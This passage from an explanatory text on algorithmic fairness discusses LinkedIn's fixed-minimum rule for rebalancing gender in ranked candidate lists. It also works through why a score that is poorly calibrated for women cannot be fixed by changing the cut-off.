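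They also propose correcting a list only when its imbalance is unlikely to have arisen by chance. If four of ten candidates are women, one random ordering in six has no woman in the first three places. LinkedIn's rule would change such a list, but a statistical test normally would not. Geyik and colleagues preferred the fixed minimum partly because it is easier to explain to recruiters.

A score that works poorly for one group is the hardest problem to fix after training. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and ten of each are qualified. The score identifies qualified men perfectly but is no better than chance for women. An employer who takes the five highest-scoring people from each group gets five qualified men but an average of only 2.5 qualified women. The list is split equally by gender, yet a qualified man has a 50% chance of selection and a qualified woman has 25%.

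The employer could equalize those chances by taking ten women, about five of them unqualified, or by choosing the men less accurately. The employer can't identify the qualified women by changing the cut-off. That requires better information about them, such as more relevant inputs, more training examples or, as in the hospital case, a different label.
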